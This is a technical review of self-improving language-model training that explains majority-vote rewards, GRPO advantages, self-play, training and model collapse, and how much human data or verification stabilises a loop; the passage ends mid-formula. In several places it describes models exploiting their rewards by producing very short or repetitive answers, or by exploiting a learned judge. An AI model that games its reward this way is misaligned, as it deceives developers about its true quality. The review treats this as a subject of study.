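# Stabilising self-improving language model training with a small amount of human guidance

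## Self-training loops and the places where people can intervene

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first set the weights by training the model on a very large body of human-written text. They then train it further on more selective material, such as worked solutions, questions with known answers, and ratings of good and bad replies. People used to produce most of that material too. In a self-training loop, developers repeatedly train the model on data or rewards that it produced itself.

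*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting models to improve themselves. Expert annotation is scarce and quickly becomes more expensive as datasets grow. And once a model is about as good as its annotators in some domain, their feedback may add little. The paper's definition of self-improvement excludes continuous human supervision but allows outside components, such as a separate program that checks answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, concludes that loops with no outside input degrade, that no practical system has to run one, and that nobody has yet established how little outside input is enough.

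### One round on one problem

Suppose developers want a model to get better at arithmetic. In this example, the model writes the problem that starts the round, "What is 17 × 24?" It then attempts it eight times. The attempts differ because the program picks each token partly at random. Five end in 408, two in 398 and one in 418.

The program then judges the eight attempts. If it has an answer key, it compares each answer with the key. Without one, a common method is to treat the most frequent answer, here 408, as correct. An answer chosen by this kind of vote is called a pseudo-label. Five of the eight attempts gave 408, so the pass rate, the share of attempts judged correct, is 62.5%. A rule called a gate then decides which generated items enter the training set. A typical gate drops problems that the model always solves, because they leave nothing to learn, and problems on which its answers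 scatter widely, because they are often badly posed. This problem falls between those extremes and passes the gate. The training program then changes the weights to make the reasoning that led to 408 more probable, and the next round starts from the changed model.

The vote happened to be right, but a pass rate computed against a pseudo-label only measures how often the attempts agree. If five attempts had made the same mistake and answered 398, the pseudo-label would have been 398, the pass rate would still have been 62.5%, and the update would have reinforced the mistake.

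*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ran this procedure at scale. In each round, one copy of a model wrote 8,000 candidate problems and another copy answered each of them ten times. The program kept a problem only if between three and seven of the ten answers matched the majority answer. The copy that wrote the problems had its own reward, 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the pass rate. That reward is highest when half the attempts agree with the majority and zero when all of them do. The multiplication above would earn 0.75, before a deduction for resembling other problems in the batch. Three rounds raised the average score of a model with four billion weights by about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. But the pseudo-labels became less accurate as the problems became harder. With GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for an answer key, 79% of them were correct in the first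 round and 63% in the third.

### How the weights change

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by imitation. Developers give the model a question and a finished answer, then adjust its weights to make that exact text more probable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that every example needs a question, a line of reasoning and an answer from human experts or a stronger model. A self-training loop uses the model's own accepted answers instead.

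In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a verifier (a person, program or model) gives each one a score called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the reward comes from checking a final answer, the dataset needs only questions and answers, not written-out reasoning.

Most of the loops discussed here use one form of reinforcement learning, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The older standard method trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same question with one another. Each attempt i receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

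Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts and r is the reward. In the example, five attempts have reward 1 and three have reward 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. Each attempt that reached 408 therefore gets an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or about +0.77, and each of the others gets −0.625 / 0.484, or about −1.29. If only two of the eight had been right, each right attempt would have received +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing. Programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate also depends on group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven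 instead of eight when computing the variance changes the +0.77 to +0.72.

The update raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other attempts. Clipping limits the effect of any single update, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy of itself. If developers keep replacing the reference copy, the penalty limits the pace of change but not the total distance the model can move. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400.

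The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so a given set of rewards produces the same advantages whether it came from an answer key or a mistaken majority vote.

### Four kinds of loop

Self-training loops differ in how much the model supplies. In the simplest case, it supplies only text, and developers train the next version on samples of that text without checking them. This is the standard setting for studies of degradation, although Chen and colleagues describe a method that improved code generation using only adjusted sampling and fine-tuning on the resulting output. It is still unclear at what point such gains stop.

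In self-training against an answer key, people supply questions and correct answers, and the model writes the worked solutions. The usual recipe is to sample several solutions, keep those that reach the right answer, fine-tune on them and repeat. Reinforcement learning can be used instead. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, comparison with the key tests only the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning passes if it guesses correctly.

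Label-free reinforcement learning removes the answer key. People still supply the questions, but the reward comes from the model's own agreement or confidence: a majority vote over its attempts, the probability it gives to its answer, or how little its outputs vary. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a related method in which the model grades its own replies and is then trained on the resulting preferences. The danger is that the model can be confident and wrong. Chen and colleagues report a diagnosis that confidence-based rewards over-reward such errors.

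In self-play, the model both writes the problems, as the question-setter (also called a challenger or proposer), and answers them, as the solver. The two roles can be copies of one model or a single model with two prompts. Huang and colleagues used two copies and a vote. Zhao and colleagues used one model and a Python interpreter. In one of their three task types, the question-setter writes a short program and an input, the interpreter runs the program, and the solver predicts the output. Their system beat earlier models trained on human-made problems from the same domains by an average of 1.8 points across mathematics and coding.

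These loops remove different kinds of human input, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of independence. Zhao and colleagues gave up human-written problems but kept a very strict verifier. Label-free reinforcement learning does the reverse, which may well be riskier. Both self-play papers have "zero data" in their subtitles, but they still depend on human input. Huang and colleagues wrote a prompt asking for new competition mathematics problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. They also chose mathematics because its answers are objective enough for a vote to work, and their starting model had learned from human text.

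### Where human input enters

People can intervene in a self-training loop at seven points. The amount of work varies widely, mainly because some contributions last and others have to be made again in every round.

| Entry point | What people supply | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Text for the original training, or documents from which the model builds problems | Once, and again at each refresh |
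| Seed problems | Example problems for the question-setter to follow | Once |
| Gate | A rule for admitting generated items | Once for a written rule; every round if people read the items |
| Labels | Correct answers | Once for a fixed set of problems; every round if the problems are new |
| Judge | A test program, a trained model or a person to score attempts | Once for a program; now and then for a trained model; every round for a person |
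| Principles | Written rules on what counts as a good or acceptable answer | Once, plus revisions |
| Decision to stop | Verified problems kept out of training, and someone to read the score | Once for the problems; every round for the reading |

The difference is clearest in labelling. A fixed set of problems needs to be labelled only once, whereas self-play produces new problems every round. Three rounds at the scale used by Huang and colleagues produce 24,000 candidate problems. Paying people to solve all of them would defeat the purpose, which is why the vote is appealing.

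Seed problems are among the interventions that need the least human effort. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) uses 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions and answers, roughly 2,300 or 11,600 items. The question-setter receives between zero and five of them at a time, and the solver trains on them alongside the generated problems. A small human-made set used throughout the loop in this way is called anchor data.

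A trained judge often needs retraining. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model trained against them for long enough learns to exploit their errors, and because retraining them takes substantial computing power. It did use them for general conversation, but in the final stage it applied preference-based rewards only during the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The table also mixes two forms of human input. In direct human judgement, a person labels, ranks or rejects something the loop has produced. Indirect human input is something people made beforehand that the loop can use without them, such as text, an answer key, a compiler or a test suite. A person can judge an item that nobody foresaw, but each item takes time. A test suite can check millions of items with almost no further human effort, but it covers only the cases its writers thought of, so faulty code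 can pass. The anchor data of Yu and colleagues is indirect input because the dataset behind it came from the web.

Many real systems fall between the two. DeepSeek-AI trained one reward model to judge safety, using 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. That model then scored new responses by itself. The company trained another reward model to judge helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of responses that DeepSeek-V3, another of its models, had compared. Counting labels alone would therefore badly overstate the human contribution.

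Chen and colleagues rank the available verifiers by reliability. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then learned judges, and last the model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use verifiers near the top of this ranking. They call this pattern qualitative, and it doesn't show how much is lost with each step down, but it suggests that the kind of human input matters at least as much as the amount.

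The decision to stop is easy to overlook because it changes nothing inside a round. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, the four-billion-weight model's average mathematics score fell from 49.1 after 45 training steps to 46.5 after 60. The researchers could see the fall because their benchmarks had independent answers. A designer likewise needs a check set of human-verified items that are kept out of training and used only to measure the model. Agreement among the solver's own attempts can't replace this set, because the attempts can keep agreeing while their answers get worse.

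### Model collapse, training collapse and drift

Model collapse is a loss of variety and accuracy in a model's output after repeated training on generated data. Rare material tends to disappear first. For example, an arithmetic model might stop writing problems about fractions and produce little except two-digit multiplication.

Training collapse is a sharp fall in true accuracy during training while the model's own reward stays high or rises. For example, all eight of a model's attempts at 17 × 24 might end in 398 instead of 408, yet its reward would be as high as it has ever been because the vote is unanimous.

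Drift is slower. The model's problems, answers or values gradually move away from what people intended, which can happen without any wrong answers. For example, arithmetic problems might turn over many rounds into trick questions about wording that no teacher would set, even while the problems stay varied and the answers correct.

Each failure calls for a different check. A check set exposes training collapse within a few rounds, but it may miss drift or a loss of variety if the old problems remain easy while the new ones move away from them. Text length can distort measures of variety. When Yu and colleagues tracked the problems generated by the method of Huang and colleagues, a score based on distinct word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later rose again, mostly because the problems had become far longer, and longer text contains more distinct pairs.

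Papers use these words loosely. Huang and colleagues call the drop after step 45 a collapse and suspect that both bad labels and a loss of diversity caused it. Either model collapse or training collapse can lower a benchmark score, so telling them apart requires checking the reward curve and the problems.

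## How a loop fails when nobody checks it

Some programs train a model by rewarding it for agreeing with its own majority answer. In each round, the program takes a vote among the model's attempts, rewards those that match the winning answer and updates the weights. The model then gives that answer more often, which makes the next vote more lopsided. A single mistaken vote does little harm, but repeating this process, called self-confirmation, strengthens a popular mistake as readily as a correct answer.

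### Two questions that training pushes apart

Suppose a program trains a model on two questions, "Is 223 prime?" and "Is 227 prime?" The correct answer to both is yes. Before training, the model answers yes with probability 0.6 for 223 and 0.4 for 227. The program samples three answers to each question, gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches the majority and 0 to the rest, and updates the weights.

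The majority answer is yes in 64.8% of such draws for 223, but in only 35.2% for 227. Most updates therefore push towards the right answer for 223 and away from it for 227. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the average push under REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method that makes each attempt more probable in proportion to its reward. With three attempts and two possible answers, the average change in the log-odds of yes, ln(p / (1 − p)), is the step size times

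F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of yes. For 223 this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.048. For 227 it gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.048. The formula is zero at p = 0.5, so a perfectly undecided question gets no average push, while any lean in either direction grows.

If the step size is 1 and every update equals its average, 22 updates take the probability of yes to about 0.90 for 223 and about 0.10 for 227. Average accuracy over the two questions is 50% at both the start and the end, but the average reward, which is the share of attempts that match the vote, rises from 0.76 to 0.91. Someone watching only the reward would therefore see steady progress. GRPO's updates go in the same directions and, with three attempts, are √2 times as large.

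When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half the probability. If it has probability 0.4 and three wrong answers have 0.2 each, the vote usually selects it and training makes it more likely. If a single wrong answer has probability 0.5, that answer usually wins. Voting is therefore safer when wrong attempts give different answers than when many of them make the same mistake.

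### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) generalise this result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). If training ran to its optimum against one fixed vote, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. With β = 1, a majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.6 would rise to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97 over three such rounds. Real updates go only part of the way to the optimum, so these figures are an upper limit on how fast the probability rises.

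A theorem by He and colleagues assumes that the same answer keeps winning the vote and that each update raises its probability. Under those assumptions, the model ends up giving that answer every time. It keeps the lines of reasoning that lead to it, in their original proportions, and drops everything else. They call this sharpening, and they extend the analysis to rewards based on the model's confidence.

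They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model with 1.7 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, separately on each of 25 competition mathematics problems, with a confidence score as the reward. On 22 of them, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident. On two problems the answer changed from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong. The outcome seems to have depended on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct. Where it was, training could correct an answer that had started out wrong.

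A label-free reward can therefore make a model give its most common answer to a question more reliably, which helps if that answer is right. But training on that question alone can't teach the model a correct answer that it rarely produces and the vote never rewards.

### Rise and fall under five rewards

On a larger scale, He and colleagues used DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on it once with the answer key and once with majority votes. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote run at first did as well as the answer-key run, and sometimes better. Then it went into training collapse, in which its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

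To test whether poor settings had caused the decline, the researchers varied the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, and the number of attempts per problem. Some choices mattered a good deal, but nearly all settings ended in decline. When the researchers combined everything that had helped, the run lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

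They compared five rewards, each with its own tuning, and the failures looked different:

| Reward | What raises it | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty at each token, on average | Repetitive text |
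| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetitive text |

The answers get shorter because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a model can raise it by writing less. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while a hundred give about 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short text, but a model can then raise the average by repeating phrases, which are easy to predict. Majority voting uses only the final answers and so avoids both problems, which may be why it lasts longer.

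The starting model also matters. When He and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes, almost none of its rewards matched an answer key by step 200. For a related model with further training on reasoning, the match stayed above 80% throughout. Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, despite being several times larger. He and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model's confidence tracks correctness before training, and they propose measuring this by the step at which the model collapses.

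The nature of the early gains is less clear. He and colleagues cite an explanation by Zhang and others that models first learn the right output format and later perform worse because training suppresses the hesitant, transitional words that support reasoning. If so, part of the early rise reflects better formatting more than better mathematics. He and colleagues don't think this explanation can predict when sharpening will help, but it is a good reason to interpret gains in the first few dozen steps cautiously.

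### Small training sets can escape

One result fits poorly with all this. He and colleagues used majority votes to train the same 1.7-billion-weight model separately on random subsets of DAPO-17k, ranging from 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds for the sizes 32, 128 and 512, the runs with 32 problems never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

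Repetition can't be the cause of the failure. Each run processed 19,200 problems in total, so the model saw each problem about once in the largest set and 600 times in the smallest, yet training on the smallest set did not fail.

A more extreme test used 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was almost always wrong. To select them, the researchers sampled 64 attempts per problem and kept problems where a wrong answer had more than 40% of the vote. After 100 steps, none of the votes in training matched the answer key. Yet accuracy on separate competition problems rose, and the model didn't collapse. Similarly, when they trained the model separately on each of six problems for which the best-rewarded attempt was mostly wrong, its answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right.

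He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, so that it memorises a few answers, some of them wrong, while its general behaviour stays much the same. They measured the distance between the trained and original models' output probabilities. After 600 steps it was 0.057 for the set of 32 problems and about twice that for the set of 512. This is fairly weak evidence for their explanation, because the outcomes differed much more sharply than the distances did.

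Still, developers can use this finding to adapt a model to a small, specific set of problems without answers. In one such run, on 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady. The largest safe set in these experiments, which trained one small model for 600 steps, was somewhere between 128 and 512 problems, and there is no reason to expect the same limit in other setups.

### Why collapse spreads between problems

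Sharpening alone doesn't explain why the number of problems should matter. If training moved the model towards its most likely answer on each question separately, a thousand questions would fare no worse than ten. Ding points out that all questions share the same weights. Some changes to those weights shift every answer in the same direction, for example towards a certain format, shorter answers or a particular number. These shared changes receive training signal from every problem, while a weight that affects only one problem receives only that problem's share.

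The two prime numbers show how this can go wrong. At the start, the push of +0.048 for 223 and the push of −0.048 for 227 cancel out in any direction they share. Suppose random variation in sampling then moves the log-odds of both questions by 0.1 towards no. The push towards yes for 223 shrinks to 0.037, and the push towards no for 227 grows to 0.058. This leaves a net push of 0.021 towards no in the shared direction, so the accidental shift grows. If this continues long enough, the model ends up answering no for 223 as well.

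Such a shift grows only while enough questions remain undecided. With three attempts per question, that means a probability of yes between about 0.21 and 0.79. Questions outside this range dampen a shared shift. Collapse is thus a race between each question settling on its own answer and the shared shift carrying all of them along. More problems slow the settling, because each gets a smaller share of the updates, but they don't slow the shared shift. Ding derives a critical number of problems:

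N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here λ is the strength of the shared direction, δ is the size of the accidental shift that starts the process, and G is larger when the model begins less confident. In a simulation with λ = 0.1 and starting probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38, the threshold was about 536 problems. Each problem settled separately below that number, but above it all problems converged on one answer and accuracy fell to chance, even though the initial majority had been right on 80% of them. The threshold's resemblance to the range that He and colleagues found means little, because Ding chose λ and the threshold varies roughly with 1/λ².

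Ding then trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to tell whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. One version, whose structure cancelled any change that pushed all answers the same way, never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias nearly every run failed. This is good evidence that the mechanism can cause collapse in a trained network, but collapse was harder to predict. Forecasts from the starting network correctly put the chance of collapse above or below 50% in 71% of cases, and most of the errors were missed collapses. For one confident starting network, the theory implied that a shared shift could hardly grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

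Rewarding variety across the whole batch discourages a model from giving the same answer to everything. In the Transformer, this kept the answers balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network moved to another pattern that depended on features of the input but was unrelated to the sums. Balanced answers are therefore weak evidence that a loop is working.

Language models can reach the extreme outcome too. Ding cites a 2025 report by Shafayat and others that prolonged training on majority votes can leave a model giving the same answer to every problem. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) describes the same kind of outcome in earlier work, in which reasoning models learned to ignore the prompt and produce a fixed template answer. A model that always gives the same answer earns a perfect reward because all its attempts agree.

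### Self-play makes the votes harder to trust

The experiments so far kept the questions fixed. In self-play the questions also change, and the reward for writing them affects how reliable the votes are. In R-Zero, Huang and colleagues start with two copies of one model, a question-setter and a solver. In each round they first train the question-setter for five steps with the solver fixed. The question-setter then writes new candidate questions, which the vote and the gate turn into a training set. The solver trains on that set for 15 steps with the question-setter fixed.

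With the deduction for repetition, the full reward for a question is

r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − |C| / B)

where p is the estimated pass rate, B is the number of questions in the batch and |C| is the size of the group of similar questions to which this one belongs. The program forms these groups by comparing overlapping words and phrases. A question with a pass rate of 0.6 earns 0.8 before the deduction. If it belongs to a group of 32 in a batch of 128, it loses 0.25 and ends at 0.55. A question in the wrong format earns nothing. Without the repetition penalty, the average mathematics score of the four-billion-weight model was 45.8 instead of 49.1.

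Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with theoretical work on learning speed. The variance of a 0-or-1 reward is p(1 − p), which peaks at p = ½, and higher variance means that the solver has more to learn. In that argument p is the true pass rate, but R-Zero estimates it from agreement with the vote. A question on which only half the attempts agree may be usefully difficult, but it may also be ambiguous, or a common mistake may have narrowly won the vote. The reward steers the question-setter towards all of these. The gate removes questions with very little agreement, which are often badly posed, but it also removes those on which eight or more of ten answers agree, where the vote is probably most reliable.

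Label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o on 200 questions per round, fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The questions also got harder. The solver from the first round scored 59% on that round's questions and 47% on those from the third.

A separate check, with Google's Gemini supplying the answers, gave lower figures of 71.0%, 56.2% and 48.8% for the same rounds, and 42.2% for the fourth. By the third round, the two checks differ by 14 points. The difference may come from the samples or from the models used in place of human-verified answers, and without such answers it is unclear which check is more accurate. Both show a steep decline, and on the Gemini figures, more than half the labels the solver was learning from were wrong by the third round.

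Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Label accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.6% in three rounds, and the mathematics score peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Do wrong labels cause the collapse?

Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels are the main reason for R-Zero's decline. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after a round in which 70.6% of the labels were correct, then got worse. The four-billion-weight model was still improving when only 48.8% were correct. They found no single level of label accuracy at which training broke down, and they suggest that a loss of variety may be a more fundamental cause.

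The lack of a common accuracy threshold doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause of the falling scores. Models of different sizes may tolerate different amounts of error, and the gap in label accuracy was narrower in the rounds when the scores fell, with 53.4% of labels correct for the smaller model and 42.2% for the larger one.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics, each under three conditions. One run used correct labels, another used majority votes as labels, and the third used majority votes but masked the wrong ones so that they had no effect on the weights. The run with unmasked votes improved briefly and then deteriorated fast, while the masked run stayed stable. The unmasked run's labels had been getting less accurate before the drop, as you would expect from self-confirmation.

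Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing cause and effect. Masking the wrong votes prevented the collapse, even though the model still trained on its own attempts and votes, so self-generated training material wasn't enough to cause the collapse. But masking also removes many of the hardest problems, and an easier training set might itself be more stable. A comparison run that dropped the same number of problems at random would help separate the two effects.

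Masking is a diagnostic rather than a low-effort remedy, because finding the wrong votes requires an answer key for every problem. Wang and colleagues propose CARE, a method for choosing a small share of problems to label.

Wrong votes don't always lead to collapse, as the run with 32 almost entirely mislabelled problems shows. Together, the experiments suggest that wrong votes do serious damage when the damage can spread through many problems. Ding's theory may explain why. When there are few problems, each settles before a shared shift can grow. Masking breaks the feedback because an answer that drifts towards the shared value usually becomes wrong and drops out of training. Applying the theory to these experiments is an inference, and Ding's trained network was far smaller than a modern language model.

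These results don't refute what Huang and colleagues say about self-play, because Wang and colleagues had no question-setter whose questions could become less varied. In R-Zero, the questions became more repetitive, and later longer, while the labels were getting worse. A masking experiment in self-play would show how much the questions and the labels each contribute to the failure.

### Collapse with a sound grader

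A check that doesn't depend on agreement can break the cycle of self-confirmation. He et al. tried one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that reaches a target. Expressions are hard to find but easy to check, so they had the model judge its own solutions in a separate prompt. Around step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the solver began to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered and true performance kept rising. The same models did clearly worse with a confidence reward.

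But even a reward from outside the model doesn't guarantee stability. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models with three and seven billion weights on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 for code that passed an automatic grader and 0 otherwise. In one run of the larger model, the share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps. By step 200 it was close to zero, although the dataset and the objective hadn't changed.

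Lin then split training into ten successive campaigns of 20 steps each. The larger model finished with an average score of 11.8% under REINFORCE and 20.7% under GRPO. Under both methods, it lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a typical campaign. GRPO did better because it carried more of its progress into the next campaign. Lin also tried a stopping rule that kept the best version from each campaign and let the next campaign run for only three steps more than that version had needed. With this rule, REINFORCE scored 22.2%, but GRPO scored only 17.0% because one of its three runs fell sharply in the last campaign.

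Self-confirmation can't explain these falls, since the model's agreement with itself played no part in the reward. Lin suggests that training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows its behaviour to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. That is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out other causes, such as an unstable update rule, which could produce a similar curve. The stopping results also rest on three runs each.

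In a training collapse, the reward stays high while the model gets worse, which a developer can't see from the reward curve. In Lin's experiments the reward fell along with the score, so someone watching the curve could have stopped the run without collecting any new labels.

The table below matches each failure to its sign and to a form of human input. Wang and colleagues provide direct evidence for removing wrong labels, and Lin provides some for stopping early. The other entries are inferred from how the failures work.

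| Failure | Visible sign | Human input that could address it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confirmation of a popular mistake | Attempts at a question become more alike while a trusted answer contradicts them | Correct answers to questions where the vote is probably wrong |
| Training collapse across many problems | The reward nears its maximum while check-set accuracy falls; in the extreme, every question gets the same answer | A check set and someone to stop the run; some correct answers in training |
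| Exploitation of a confidence reward | Answers become very short or repetitive | A person to read samples; an answer key or test program in place of the confidence score |
| Worsening labels in self-play | On a verified sample, votes become less accurate each round | Labels for some new questions, or a better verifier |
| Narrowing of generated questions | New questions repeat a few forms | Human-made example problems or source texts; a gate against near-duplicates |
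| Over-training against a sound grader | The reward itself peaks and then falls | A decision to stop and return to the best saved version |

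## How much human data to keep in the training mix

The collapses described so far came from rewards, but model collapse can also happen without any reward. The usual remedy is to keep some human-made data in the training set. Published results differ widely on how much is needed. One requires a single human data point per round, while another guarantees stability only when human data vastly outnumber generated data. A simple example, a bell curve, shows where most of this disagreement comes from.

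### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose human data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is also a normal distribution, and training sets its mean and variance to those of the training sample. In round 1, training uses 100 numbers from the human data. Each later round draws 100 numbers from the current model, fits a new model to them, and then discards the numbers.

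The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the 100 numbers from their own mean. They always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so the fitted variance is on average 99/100 of the variance of the curve that produced them. The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of its starting value.

That average makes the loop look better than it usually is, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull it up. The median run keeps only about 0.13 of the original variance. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) isolate this effect in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* by fixing the mean at its true value, which removes the 1% bias. The expected variance then stays at 1, but the probability that a run's variance has fallen below any given positive level approaches 1 as the rounds continue.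 The average squared error of the variance is (1 + 2/n)ᵀ − 1 for n samples a round and T rounds, which comes to 6.2 when both are 100. The error is this large because a few runs become far too wide, while almost all the others eventually lose their spread.

The centre of the curve also drifts, because each sample's mean misses the current centre by a random amount and nothing corrects the error. On average, the squared distance between the curve's centre and the true one grows by as much as the variance shrinks, so the two averages always add up to 1. After 100 rounds, the variance averages 0.37 and the squared distance 0.63. Eventually the curve narrows to a spike in a random place. The equivalent language model would write the same text every time, and which text it wrote would depend on chance.

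Shumailov and others brought this problem to wide attention with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. According to Xu and colleagues, Shumailov's team showed that a bell curve refitted to samples of constant size loses its variance and can end up far from the true mean.

### Replace, accumulate or refresh

The loop above replaces its data in every round. Developers can instead let data accumulate, keeping the original human data and everything the models have generated since. Or they can add new human data each round.

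Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller part of the whole. In round t, the newest 100 numbers are only 1/t of the data, so their sampling error moves the centre 1/t as far as it would if they were the only data. The squared movements shrink as 1/t², which sums to π²/6, or about 1.64, over all rounds, so the expected squared error of the centre starts at 0.01 and never exceeds 0.017. According to Xu and colleagues, Gerstgrasser and others (2024) showed that accumulation controls the error in linear regression, and Dey and Donoho (2024) extended this to a much wider class of models.

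For the refresh regime, let k of the n numbers in each round be new human ones. Write V for the expected variance and M for the expected squared distance between the fitted centre and the true one. Each round changes M to

M′ = (1 − k/n)² M + [k/n + (1 − k/n) V] / n

The first term is smaller than M because the human numbers pull the centre back. The second term is the new sampling error. V and M still add up to 1, so substituting V = 1 − M and setting M′ = M gives the level at which the loop settles:

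M = 1 / (2k + 1 − k(k + 1)/n)

With one human number in 100, M is 1/2.98, or 0.34, and the expected variance settles at 0.66. With ten in 100, M is 1/19.9, or 0.05, and the expected variance settles at 0.95.

| Regime | Human share of the data in round 100 | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Expected variance in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Refresh with 1 human number in 100 | 1% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
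| Refresh with 10 human numbers in 100 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accumulate, with no new human numbers | 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Two of these loops have the same human share in round 100, yet one has kept 98% of its variance and the other 68%. So the percentage of human data means little unless you also know what makes up the rest. The accumulating loop keeps its human numbers and the output of its earliest, most accurate models, but its training set has grown to 10,000 numbers as a result.

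Bertrand and others (2024) studied another mixture, which *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) describes as mostly human data, with the rest generated by the latest model only. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises the result as a guarantee against collapse when the synthetic share is small.

Xu and colleagues also found that generating a larger sample each round can limit the damage without further human data. If the variance is fixed at 1 and each round replaces the data, the expected squared error of the mean is the sum of 1/n over all the sample sizes used. Doubling the generated sample every round keeps that sum below twice the error of the first fit, but the tenth generated sample would have to be 1,024 times the size of the original dataset. Slower growth also works as long as it is faster than linear, though a biased fitting method needs faster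 growth still. Collapse in this example is an accumulation of sampling error, which developers can reduce with computing power as well as with human data, although extra generated samples only preserve what the first model learned from the original data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes recovery from collapse as nearly impossible, but for the bell curve this is true only when no human data are added. With ten human numbers added each round, even a curve that has collapsed to zero variance at the true centre regains about 90% of its eventual spread in 22 rounds. Developers who have saved their human data and an early version of the model can also restart training from those.

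### One human data point per round

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies repeated retraining of models from exponential families, which include the bell curve, coin flips and the Poisson distribution for counts. Fitting such a model requires only a fixed set of averages from the data. When the model trains only on its own samples, the expected value of each average in the next round equals its current value. The averages therefore drift at random, with no tendency to return to their earlier values, until they reach a state they can't leave, such as a coin-flip model that produces only heads.

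Adding data from outside the loop can prevent this. If m outside points arrive in every round, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−2m D(q, θ))

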